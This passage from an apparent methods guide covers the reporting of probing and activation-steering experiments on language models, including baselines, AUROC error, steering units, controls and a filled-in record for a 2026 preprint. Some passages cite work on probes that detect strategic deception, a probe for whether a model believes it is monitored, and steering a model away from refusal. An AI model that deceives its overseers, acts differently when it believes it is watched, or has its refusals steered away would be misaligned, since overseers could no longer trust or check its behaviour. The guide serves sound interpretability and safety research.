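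Text-only classifiers, like the one Noël fitted, often do surprisingly well. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) fitted probes for ten emotions on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The probes were 63.6% accurate, compared with 10% for chance. A classifier that counted words, giving rare ones more weight, was 54.6% accurate, so it achieved more than four-fifths of the probes' gain over chance. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a similar classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC on Gemma and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama.

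*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat both the majority class and a text classifier run on the prompt before it counts as evidence of information inside the model. This rule is a useful minimum, but passing it doesn't show that the information is missing from the text. The model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough reader could find the same information there.

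The classifier also needs all the text available at the probed token. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes beat a text classifier only slightly before a model reasoned and by much more afterwards. But the classifier received only the prompt, while the later activations could also carry information from the written reasoning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) avoids this mismatch by ending the text input at the exact character where the activation was read. It also gives the text to a strong embedding model instead of only counting words.

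The simplest comparison for a probe's accuracy is the accuracy of the model's own answer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects one of nine sentences into a model's activations. At the last prompt token, a probe predicts which sentence was injected, and the model answers the same question with a digit. If the probe is more accurate, the activations contain information that the model fails to report.

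When an answer would be unreliable, a team can use other features of the output, such as the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Sadeghi and Becker found that a probe was no better than this entropy at separating wrong answers that varied between samples from wrong answers that the model repeated.

### How far chance can take an AUROC

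For a probe that has learned nothing, tested on n₁ positive and n₂ negative examples that are all independent and have no tied scores, the variance of the AUROC is

(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂)

For 200 against 200, the variance is 401/480,000, so the standard error is 0.029. For 27 against 27, the variance is 55/8,748 and the standard error is 0.079. About 95% of useless probes would therefore score between 0.44 and 0.56 on the larger set and between 0.34 and 0.66 on the smaller one.

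The formula applies only to chance performance. At an AUROC of 0.9, a standard approximation gives standard errors of about 0.016 and 0.044. The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. If 400 statements are 100 facts written in four templates each, and all four versions of a fact always get the same score, the set is only as informative as 50 independent examples per class, and the standard error at chance doubles to 0.058.

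The table extends the earlier example of a useless probe whose layer a team picks on the test data. It again assumes independent attempts.

| Attempts | Average best, 200 v 200 | Exceeded 5% of the time | Average best, 27 v 27 | Exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.630 |
| 4 | 0.530 | 0.565 | 0.582 | 0.677 |
| 10 | 0.544 | 0.574 | 0.622 | 0.704 |
| 32 | 0.560 | 0.585 | 0.664 | 0.734 |

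Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 32 layers amount to fewer than 32 independent attempts, but nobody knows in advance how many. A team can avoid guessing by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, a few hundred times with freshly shuffled labels each time, or with random directions if the original direction was borrowed. The spread of the best scores from these runs shows what the search produces by chance.

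*Why2Speak* avoids scoring a layer on the same data used to choose it. It uses nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer within each training portion and scores it on the portion left out. Bollepally and colleagues chose the best of 29 levels by cross-validation and then tested it once on 800 new examples. Its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 63.6%. The test accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the drop could be due to selection or chance.

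### What the bootstrap leaves out

Many papers give a bootstrap interval. The team draws test examples at random with replacement, recalculates the AUROC, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. (If examples come in groups, it should draw whole groups.)

This bootstrap keeps the probe, the prompts and the layer fixed, so it measures how much the score might vary across test examples of the same kind, but not across fitting sets, prompt wordings or random splits. Suppose that the standard error from test examples is 0.016, refitting on new samples adds a standard deviation of 0.02, and rewording the prompts adds 0.03. If these are independent, the total is √(0.016² + 0.02² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.039, more than twice the bootstrap estimate.

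Refitting also shows whether the direction is stable. Gao and colleagues refitted the probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the fitting and validation data, and averaged the cosine between the resulting directions, ignoring sign. The median across 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. Two probes can have the same AUROC but differ in stability, which matters if someone plans to steer with the direction.

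To compare two probes, a team should bootstrap the difference between their scores on the same examples. In one of Sadeghi and Becker's runs, the AUROC was 0.960 at λ = τ and 0.0065 lower at 10τ. The interval for the first score ran from 0.952 to 0.968, which includes the second score. But the two directions tended to get the same examples right, so the standard error of the difference was only 0.0023. The difference is therefore probably real.

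The record should also give the number of configurations that the team tried, including those it abandoned:

> We compared 480 configurations (32 layers, 3 pooling rules and 5 penalties) on the selection split and scored one of them on the test split. We dropped an earlier prompt set after seeing its selection scores.

If a team makes several comparisons on the test data, it can correct for their number. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cut-off. Sadeghi and Becker applied it to 18 comparisons of pooling rules, six of which they left out of their table. Counting only the 12 they printed would have loosened the first cut-off from 0.0028 to 0.0042.

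## Recording the scale of an intervention

Steering adds one more setting to search over, the strength of the intervention. Papers often report it as a bare number, such as "coefficient 4", which readers can't interpret unless they know what it multiplies.

### Units of strength

Here d is the steering direction scaled to length one, and ‖h‖ is the length, or norm, of an activation h. The coefficient α is 4 in every row of this table, but it multiplies a different quantity in each. The numbers describe an invented layer where a typical residual-stream vector has length 300 and the mean-difference direction v has length 45.

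| Unit | What the code adds | Length added | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of the raw direction | αv | 180 | 0.60 |
| Activation units | αd | 4 | 0.013 |
| Fractions of the residual norm | α‖h‖d | 1,200 | 4.00 |
| Gaps between class means | α(v·d)d | 180 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviations of projections | ασd | 60 | 0.20 |
| Multiples of a feature's maximum activation | αAf | 240 | 0.80 |

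Here σ = 15 is the standard deviation of the projections d·h over a set of examples. The last row applies to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The vector f is the feature's direction, with length one here, and A = 60 is the highest activation the feature reached on some body of text.

"Coefficient 4" can therefore mean a push of 4 units, which would barely affect the model, or one of 1,200 units, which would far outweigh everything else in the activation. The rows for raw multiples and class gaps match only because the steering direction is the mean difference itself.

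To reuse a coefficient, a reader also needs information that depends on its unit: the saved vector for raw multiples, the residual norm for fractions, the examples used to compute σ for standard deviations, and the text used to measure A for feature maximums. The formula in *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scales a logistic-regression direction to length one, so α is in activation units. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) rescales the mean-difference directions for seven behaviours to their average length at each layer. A coefficient of 1 then adds a vector of that average length, which may be longer or shorter than the behaviour's original direction.

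### One push in several units

With the raw direction, a coefficient of 1 gives

relative strength = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖ = 1 × 45 / 300 = 0.15

Suppose the team also has a logistic-regression direction with a cosine of 0.4 to the mean difference. Along this direction the class means are 45 × 0.4 = 18 units apart, so a push of one class gap adds 18 units and has a relative strength of 0.06.

The next table compares pushes of 45 units along each direction. We assume that the saved logistic weights have length 0.5, and that the standard deviation within a class is 15 along the mean difference and 5 along the logistic direction.

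| Unit | Mean difference | Logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activation units | 45 | 45 |
| Relative strength | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Multiples of the saved vector | 1 | 90 |
| Class gaps | 1 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviations | 3 | 9 |

The standard deviation is smaller along the logistic direction, as is usual for a good classifier. Pushing an activation 45 units along this direction moves it nine standard deviations, probably further than any ordinary text would. The relative strength does not reflect this difference, since it is 0.15 in both columns.

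Real norms can be close to the invented ones. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, while it assessed photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings. The steering direction was the mean difference between frightening and neutral scenes. At the three steered layers, the residual norms were about 244 to 391 and the directions were 33 to 59 long, so one class gap (the length of the direction) was roughly a seventh of the norm. Zhou used a coefficient of 0.5 class gaps, a relative strength of about 0.07 at each layer.

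Zhou chose class gaps as the unit because a coefficient of 1 in norm units would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. This is a good reason not to try a coefficient of 1, but 0.07 in norm units would have given the same intervention. The unit mainly affects which strengths a team thinks to try.

### The average norm or each token's own

A relative strength of 0.15 can mean 0.15 times each token's own norm or 0.15 times an average norm. If the average is 300 and the code adds 45 units to every token, the relative strength is 0.225 for a token of norm 200 and 0.10 for one of norm 450. If the code instead scales the addition to each token's norm, it adds 30 units to the first token and 67.5 to the second.

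*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured how much activation norms vary in seven models. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token had an unusual norm, and the norms of later tokens were fairly stable. In Gemma 2, norms varied much more at most layers.

A first token with an unusually large norm can distort the average norm. Suppose a text has 50 tokens, one with a norm of 5,000 and the others with norms of 300. The average is then 394, and a relative strength of 0.15 adds 59 units instead of 45. A team that uses an average should therefore say which tokens it included and whether it left out the start token.

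Raj averages over unsteered activations from calibration data. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses each token's own norm and makes this clear by including a token index in the formula.

### Steerability and model size

Differences in units can create a trend across models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found this in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, using five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They steered towards concepts such as Paris, using the mean difference in activations between sentences about the concept and neutral sentences.

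They began with a simple procedure, in which they added the raw direction with the same coefficient at a fixed layer and measured the probability of the target's first token. The effect rose with every step in model size, which looks like an ability that emerges with scale. (They point out that nobody in the steering literature had claimed this, and they cite a study in which steering became less effective in larger models.)

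At the same coefficient, the intervention was more than twice as strong in some models as in others, relative to the residual norm. The length of the raw direction divided by that norm ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across the models, with no clear relation to model size.

Wu and colleagues then changed three things. First, they set the strength as a fraction of the residual norm. Their formula has an index for the layer but none for the token, so the norm could be an average or each token's own. Second, they replaced the readout with the difference in log-probability between target words, such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", and control words for Tokyo. Third, they chose the layer and strength using some of their 24 concepts, rather than by hand, and measured the effect on the rest.

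| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate at a fixed layer and strength | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pass rate, setting chosen on other concepts | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Effect on log-probability, setting chosen on other concepts | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

A concept passes if its direction favours the target words, the control's direction does the reverse and random directions do neither. The top row suggests that steerability falls sharply in larger models, the opposite of the original trend. But that row appears to use only eight concepts, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.25 is two concepts.

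When Wu and colleagues chose the setting on other concepts, steering worked in every model, and its effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). The smallest and largest models are about 4.5 doublings apart, so the upper limit would mean an increase of 3.3 across that range, which is sizeable compared with effects of 7 to 17. They therefore report no detectable trend and don't claim that steerability is constant.

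Even this interval is probably too narrow for a claim about model size, because it comes from resampling the concepts and not the models. An ordinary regression on the five effects in the table gives a similar slope, with an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3, so these five separately trained models provide very little evidence about the effect of size.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that correcting any one of the units, the readout or the operating point is enough to remove the trend. Their evidence is most direct for the readout. They tested raw and normalised units, each with a fixed and a chosen operating point, and found no significant slope in any of the four combinations. All four used the new readout, so the results do not establish whether normalising the strength would have been enough with the old one. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22, and its interval,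 from −0.02 to +0.62, only just included zero. With all three corrections, the slope was larger, at +0.31, so correcting the units and operating point did not flatten the trend.

### What a norm fraction leaves out

Relative strength is the best single number for comparing layers and models, but equal values need not have equal effects. Raj steered one behaviour at seven depths, always with a relative strength of 0.20, and measured the change in the other behaviours. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Relative strength was better at predicting how much accuracy the model lost in predicting ordinary text, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across 56 steering settings.

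The other units also have weaknesses. Class gaps depend on the contrast prompts, so more extreme examples make the unit larger. Standard deviations depend on the reference texts, and if the data hardly vary along a direction, a change of several standard deviations may still be too small to affect the output.

Adding a vector along d both turns the activation towards d and changes the activation's length, as Aparin and Gaintseva point out. Suppose an activation of length 300 is at right angles to d. Adding 45 units along d gives a cosine of 0.15 with d and hardly changes the length. Reaching a cosine of 0.7 takes 294 units, which increases the length to 420. Rotating the activation to the same cosine keeps its length at 300.

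This difference in length can matter. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 and then lengthened them by 20%. The lengthening lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the target behaviours by only about 2.5 percentage points. But when they added the same vector at every token, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. They tested only one layer per model and one random seed, so the 20% is not a recommended setting.

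A rotation is set by an angle rather than an additive coefficient, and other methods partly replace the activation with a transformed copy. Xenos and colleagues compared such methods with additive ones by letting each use its own range of settings. On their emotion and personality tests, they reported the strongest expression of the target that each method achieved while keeping fluency and adherence to the prompt above 85 out of 100. This comparison needs no common unit, but the ranking of methods depends on the quality limit, so they also reported results for other limits.

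A team can still measure how far any method moved the activations by averaging ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖ over tokens. This average is 0.76 for the rotation above and 0.98 for the addition that reaches the same cosine. The safest record includes the raw coefficient, the length of the saved vector, the residual norm, and the class gap and standard deviation along the direction, so that readers can convert the strength into whichever unit they need.

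### The rest of the intervention

Different operations can use the same direction and number. In this table, d is (1, 0), and the last two columns show each operation's effect on two activations.

| Operation | New activation | (3, 4) becomes | (−3, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | h + 2d | (5, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| Remove | h − (d·h)d | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Clamp to 2 | h + (2 − d·h)d | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
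| Rotate to a cosine of 0.8 | ‖h‖(0.8d + 0.6u) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |

(The vector u has length one and points along the part of h at right angles to d.)

Addition moves both activations by 2. Clamping moves one by 1 and the other by 5, and it moves (3, 4) backwards because that activation's projection was already above 2. If a paper reports only that the feature was "set to 2", readers can't tell whether that means adding 2 or clamping to 2.

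If a team steers at several layers, the added vectors accumulate in the residual stream. Zhou fitted separate directions at layers 22, 23 and 24 and appears to have added all three in the same run. If they point the same way and the layers in between leave them unchanged, their combined relative strength is between 0.16 and 0.19 by the end of layer 24, more than twice the strength at a single layer. The record should include the strength at each layer and whether the team steered at those layers in the same run.

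The choice of tokens and phase matters as much as the scale. An experiment can steer the model while it processes the prompt, while it generates the answer, or both. Raj steers from the start of the answer, while Zhou's main runs steer during both phases. Zhou's system also works in two stages. The model first describes the photographs, then uses that description, similar cases and inspection rules to decide whether a building is unsafe.

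| When Zhou steered | Change in share of unsafe buildings flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | +48.6 points | +30.6 to +66.7 |
| Describing the photographs | +45.9 points | +27.8 to +63.4 |
| Deciding from a fixed description | +2.7 points | 0.0 to +9.1 |

A team that steered only the decision would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that the direction was unrelated to judgements of danger. Reports of null results should therefore state the layer, tokens and phase of the intervention, as reports of positive results should.

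Teams should also define the sign. "Positive refusal steering" should mean that the model refuses more, but a script that subtracts the classes in the other order reverses the effect. Teams should report results for both signs, because their effects are often unequal. When Raj's models wrote free text, steering away from refusal lowered the average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25 on a scale of 0 to 4. Steering towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51.

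For generated text, the record should include the decoding method, any repetition penalty, the length limit, and the number of prompts and of answers per prompt. A repetition penalty can hide the repetitive text that would reveal too strong an intervention. The number of answers limits the precision of the results. If half of the answers show a behaviour, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 independent answers and 2.5 with 400.

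Xenos and colleagues report most of these settings. For example, they used greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) with no repetition penalty, and switched off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B. They also print the full instructions for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that judged most of the answers. They are less clear about the length limit, which is 300 tokens in the general settings but 128 in the description of the human ratings. The judge rated concept, relevance and fluency in separate calls on AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards a wide range of concepts, but gave all its ratings in one call on the emotion and personality tests, where one rating could influence another.

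### From a sweep to an operating point

A record should include the whole dose-response curve, which shows the effect at every strength tested. Wu and colleagues found that the effect rose with strength, peaked at a low or intermediate value, and then fell as the intervention degraded the model's output. The peak came at different strengths in different models, so a fixed strength can be too weak for one model and too strong for another, even in norm units.

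A report should also give the range of the sweep. Wu and colleagues found that every model worked best at 80% of its depth, but this was the deepest of the three layers tested, so the true optimum may be deeper. Zhou found no usable strength for a sadness direction. Every positive coefficient tested made the model label nearly all images as sad, but the smallest was 0.5, and a smaller one might have worked.

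The curve depends on the readout too. In an example from Wu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a fluent story set in Paris at a relative strength of 0.2, but at 0.35 it mostly repeated "Parisian" and "Paris". To find the best strength by log-probability, they tried 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Most of these would probably ruin that story, so a strength that does well on log-probabilities may be useless for writing.

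An operating point needs a selection rule, and Raj's is unusually explicit. Raj first chose a layer for each behaviour by its effect on validation questions with two possible answers. Raj then chose the coefficient with the largest gain at that layer, among those that kept the loss on three general benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, Raj measured this loss by the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy, on the worst of the three benchmarks. The invented sweep below applies this rule at the layer with a residual norm of 300 and a direction of length 45.

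| Coefficient | Relative strength | Gain in behaviour | Worst lower limit on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.05 | −0.6 points |
| 1.0 | 0.150 | 0.11 | −1.4 points |
| 1.5 | 0.225 | 0.15 | −2.8 points |
| 2.0 | 0.300 | 0.13 | −7.1 points |

With a budget of 1 point, the rule selects a coefficient of 0.5. With a budget of 3 or 5 points, it selects 1.5, because 2.0 exceeds both budgets. If no coefficient qualifies, the model is left unsteered.

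Raj then fixed each choice and tested it on new behavioural questions and new benchmark questions, for four models, seven behaviours and both signs.

| Budget | Cases with a usable coefficient | Behaviour still changed | Benchmarks still within budget | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

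The average behavioural gain was almost the same on the new questions (0.124) as on the validation questions (0.125). The benchmark results replicated less well, especially with the tightest budget, but chance may explain much of this. With 1,500 questions, a harmless push that changes as many answers for the better as for the worse will still miss a 1-point budget if it changes more than about 4% of them. Raj also says uncertainty may explain the low survival rate.

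Raj prints the chosen layers in a table but shows the chosen coefficients and relative strengths only in a figure. For the experiments at a fixed relative strength, the conversion is in the text:

α = 0.20 × (average residual norm) / (average direction length)

At the invented layer this gives 0.20 × 300 / 45 ≈ 1.33.

Zhou used a simpler rule on a separate task, in which the model named the emotion in a photograph. A strength was usable if the model kept at least 85% of its original accuracy and gave the target emotion for no more than 80% of images. A coefficient of 2 raised the share of validation images labelled as fear from 5.4% to 60.4%, but it failed the rule because accuracy fell from 0.611 to 0.368. A coefficient of 0.5 passed, and raised the share of fear labels by only 7.5 points on the 280 validation images but by 45.7 points on the 280 test images. Chance can't plausibly explain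 a gap that large, so the operating point was less stable than it appeared in validation.

Researchers cannot safely copy an operating point from one model to another. Raj cites *Steering off Course*, a 2025 ACL paper by Da Silva and colleagues, as part of the evidence that steering effects vary substantially between prompts, concepts and models. The results of Wu and colleagues are consistent with this. The chosen setting gave an effect of 29.4 in Phi-3.5-mini and 6.9 in Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size.

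An entry for the invented sweep could read:

> We added αv at the output of block 14 (blocks are numbered 0–31), from the first generated token onwards, without renormalising. `direction.npy` holds v, which has length 45 and points towards agreement with the user. The mean residual norm was 300 over 2,000 unsteered response tokens. We tested α from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and chose 1.5 (relative strength 0.225) on the selection split, allowing a benchmark drop of up to 3 points. `sweep.csv` has the results for every α.

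### Controls of equal strength

Any large enough intervention can change a model's answers, so a report should compare the steering result with results from other directions of the same length, applied at the same site with the same coefficient. Raj made this comparison with three kinds of control direction at 109 operating points, using 20 directions of each kind.

| Control | What it keeps the same | Points where the real direction beat the 97.5th percentile |
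|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length of the push | 96% |
| Random direction with adjusted strength | Disruption of unrelated prompts | 84% |
| Mean difference with random signs | Length, examples and method | 72% |

For the middle row, Raj adjusted each random direction until it changed the next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the real direction did. The last row uses the same kind of control as Noël's test of probe directions. All three kinds of control had average effects close to zero, but individual directions with random signs were the hardest for the real direction to beat. A random direction of equal length is a sensible minimum, but a team that has contrast pairs can easily run the harder random-sign test too.

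Cho and colleagues use a random direction as one control and the part of it at right angles to the probe direction as another. When activations have thousands of numbers, these are nearly the same vector, so the second control adds very little to the first. With 3,584 numbers, for example, the cosine between a random direction and the probe direction is usually within about 0.03 of zero.

The number of control directions sets a limit on the p-value. If k of n random directions do at least as well as the real one, a cautious estimate is

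p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

so five directions can never give less than 1/6, or about 0.17, and it takes 20 to get below 0.05. In one of Zhou's checks, the real direction raised the share of unsafe buildings flagged by 62.2 points and the best of five random ones by 10.8, but the p-value was still 0.17. That check also used a coefficient of 1, twice the strength of the main experiment. Zhou acknowledges that there were too few random directions.

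A team should also try a simpler way to get the same behaviour. In the AxBench comparison by Xenos and colleagues, a plain instruction in the prompt beat every steering method on all three models.

### Measuring side effects

A higher score on the target behaviour can hide a loss elsewhere in the same task. Before steering, Zhou's model flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. With the fear direction, it flagged 28 of the unsafe buildings but also 10 of the others. Zhou also calculated how well the model separated the two groups, regardless of how readily it flagged buildings. This measure fell from 1.52 to 1.03, so steering made the model more likely to call a building unsafe but somewhat worse at telling unsafe buildings from the others.

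An intervention can harm some abilities even if the team protects others. At the operating points chosen with a 3-point budget, Raj measured two abilities that had not been used to choose those points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 percentage points on average. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, so the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 settings.

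Steering may affect the target behaviour differently when the model writes freely. Raj's directions had changed the models' choices between two given answers. When GPT-5.6 Sol rated free text, sycophancy scores moved as intended, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. But both negative and positive steering raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Raj did not check these ratings against human ones, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

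When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, the answers to 7 of 24 prompts were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. The same happened with 5 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it towards hallucination. Raj left these prompts out of the ratings, together with their unsteered versions, and reports how many there were. Without that count, readers would not know that the ratings cover only prompts for which the steered model finished its answer.

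## A completed record and how to check one

Details such as Raj's count of unfinished answers are easy to overlook in a paper's prose, and even easier to leave out. A fixed list of fields makes the gaps visible. The list below is a proposal based on evidence about which omissions change a result. No journal, conference or community has adopted it.

The example is a recent preprint, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, in which Bajwa and Poesio (2026) documented their choices more fully than most teams do.

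### Three behaviours in one pipeline

Bajwa and Poesio fitted probes for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then steered the same model with some of the directions.

| Behaviour | Fitting data | Transfer data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 306 true facts, cut off five words early, each after a system prompt that calls the assistant honest and after one that calls it deceptive | AI Liar, 54 examples; Roleplaying, 742 examples |
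| High stakes | Requests that GPT-4o wrote about situations with low or high stakes | Anthropic-HH, 2,984 real conversations |
| Sycophancy | A professor states a belief, and the assistant agrees or corrects it | The same exchange about arithmetic, 1,000 examples |

The high-stakes data come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al.). The deception design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Apollo Research).

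The experiment compared five probes at one layer per behaviour: two mean-difference directions, two logistic regressions, and a logistic probe with learned attention pooling. AUROCs ranged from 0.885 to 1.000 on held-out examples of the same kind, and most were lower on the transfer sets.

| Probe | AI Liar | Roleplaying | Anthropic-HH | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
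| Mean difference, all tokens | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic, all tokens | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

AI Liar resembles the fitting data, because both classes contain the same answers and only the system prompt differs. In Roleplaying the answers differ, and the best probe reached only 0.706. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, that probe caught 7.8% of deceptive ones.

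For steering, they used the three directions that draw on all tokens and added them at five neighbouring layers. They measured the effect in two ways. In one, the model reads a transcript without the behaviour and answers whether the behaviour is present. The readout is P(yes) − P(no), and they report the normalised indirect effect (NIE):

NIE = (steered − unsteered) / (readout on transcripts with the behaviour − unsteered)

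If the readout is −0.5 without the behaviour and +0.3 with it, and steering raises the −0.5 to −0.1, the NIE is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In the other test, the model writes an answer under steering and Claude Haiku 4.5 rates it from 1 to 10.

The mean difference moved the readout most for deception and high stakes, and the attention direction moved it most consistently for sycophancy. The written answers changed much less on the transfer sets. The exception was sycophancy at a coefficient of +1 along the mean difference, where the rating on arithmetic rose from 1.04 to 9.42. In that case, the readout moved the wrong way (−0.92), and the coherence rating fell from 8.17 to 4.17.

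Bajwa and Poesio conclude that for two of the behaviours, but not for sycophancy, logistic regression detects better and the mean difference steers better. They caution that they did not steer with the last-token mean difference, their best sycophancy detector.

### The claim field

The claim comes first in the record because it determines which other fields matter. Four common claims need different evidence.

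| Claim | Evidence it needs | What Bajwa and Poesio report |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | A score on new examples of the same kind, above controls for chance and for cues in the text | High scores, no such controls |
| The probe transfers | A score on data that differ in a named way and played no part in any choice | Four transfer sets, with mixed results |
| The direction steers | A larger change in the output than control directions of equal length cause, with side effects | A clear change in some readouts, little in most written answers, no control directions |
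| The model uses the direction | A weaker behaviour when the team removes the direction from ordinary runs, but not when it removes control directions | Not tested |

Adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, because a large enough addition can produce the behaviour through an unusual mechanism. If removing a direction doesn't change the behaviour, the model may still normally use it, since the same information may also be carried elsewhere in the model.

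A forum post by a single author, *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe*, gives examples of both problems and proposes separate verdicts for adding and removing a direction. In the post, a probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting one tag from the prompt lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length made little difference.

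The author also tested a refusal direction that earlier work had found to be causal. Removing it cut refusals from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed them by 2 points. Adding it raised refusals to 98%, but subtracting it changed them by only 18 points, hardly more than the 17 points from a control direction. Under the author's rules, these results are enough to conclude that the model uses the direction, but not enough for the strongest verdict on steering.

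Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, say papers that make causal claims should list their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an observed effect supports the claim. For example, if a team removes a probe's direction, one assumption is that this removes everything the model represents about the concept.

The audit covered ten hand-picked interpretability papers, all coded by one person. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five presented another measure, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as if it settled the causal question, and three partly did so.

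In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section. They saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and an abstract could hardly contain a section on assumptions, so this result adds little to the first. They also counted 19 to 26 papers that substituted another measure, depending on how the team resolved disagreements. The coders had low agreement on whether a paper disclosed assumptions (a kappa of 0.26), and labels from a later recoding matched the original labels even less (0.08).

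Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither audit can estimate how common the problem is, but their request doesn't depend on the counts. In a record, a claim that the model uses a direction should come with its assumptions, a test of at least one of them, and a result that would count against the claim.

### The record, filled in

Readers need the fields marked R to rerun the experiment and those marked J to judge it. Fields marked S apply only to steering. "Open" means the paper doesn't settle the point, although the published code may.

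| Part | Field | Use | Entry for Bajwa and Poesio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Type of claim | J | Decodable, transfers, steers |
| Claim | Assumptions and known threats | J | Limitations include a possible echo shortcut and an unvalidated judge |
| Model | Name | R | `meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct` |
| Model | Revision of weights and tokenizer | R | Open |
| Model | Precision and hardware | R | 8-bit weights, one NVIDIA RTX 5090; precision of saved activations open |
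| Model | Software | R | scikit-learn 1.9.0, transformers 4.57.6, torch 2.11.0 built for CUDA 12.8, bitsandbytes 0.49.2 |
| Model | Full prompts with token IDs | R, J | Example texts and token counts; IDs open |
| Site | Layer and numbering | R | Residual stream, layers 12 (deception), 20 (high stakes) and 19 (sycophancy) of 32; first number, and input or output, open |
| Site | Tokens | R, J | Assistant's reply for deception and sycophancy; all message text for high stakes |
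| Site | Pooling | R, J | Last token, mean of token scores, or learned attention |
| Datasets | Exact files | R | SHA-256 hashes and fixed commits for deception and sycophancy, a Hugging Face revision for high stakes; values in the repository |
| Datasets | Labelling rule | J | Deception: system prompt. High stakes: situation. Sycophancy: agreement with a false claim |
| Datasets | Counts | J | Deception: 306 pairs. High stakes: 1,500 per class, 500 held out. Sycophancy: 1,368 per class for fitting, 347 for testing |
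| Datasets | Cue checks | J | None reported |
| Splits | Fitting and test data | R, J | 80/20, by fact; the high-stakes counts don't match this |
| Splits | Selection | J | Cross-validation on the training data, with pairs kept together |
| Splits | What changes on transfer | J | AI Liar: scenarios. Roleplaying: label moves to the answer. Anthropic-HH: real conversations. Arithmetic: topic |
| Fit | Logistic regression | R | Standardised inputs, L2 penalty with λ = 10, no intercept, lbfgs, up to 1,000 iterations; penalty formula and class weights open |
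| Fit | Attention probe | R | One query vector, AdamW, 200 epochs, learning rate 0.005, weight decay 0.001 |
| Fit | Seeds | R | 42; 0, 1 and 2 for the attention probe |
| Fit | Configurations tried | J | 32 layers, five probes; abandoned runs open |
| Results | Scores and intervals | J | AUROC with 95% bootstrap intervals; whether pairs stay together in the bootstrap open |
| Results | Scores by layer | J | Plotted for all 32 layers |
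| Results | Controls | J | None reported |
| Intervention | Operation and layers | R, S | Addition at layers 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for the others, with a separate direction at each layer |
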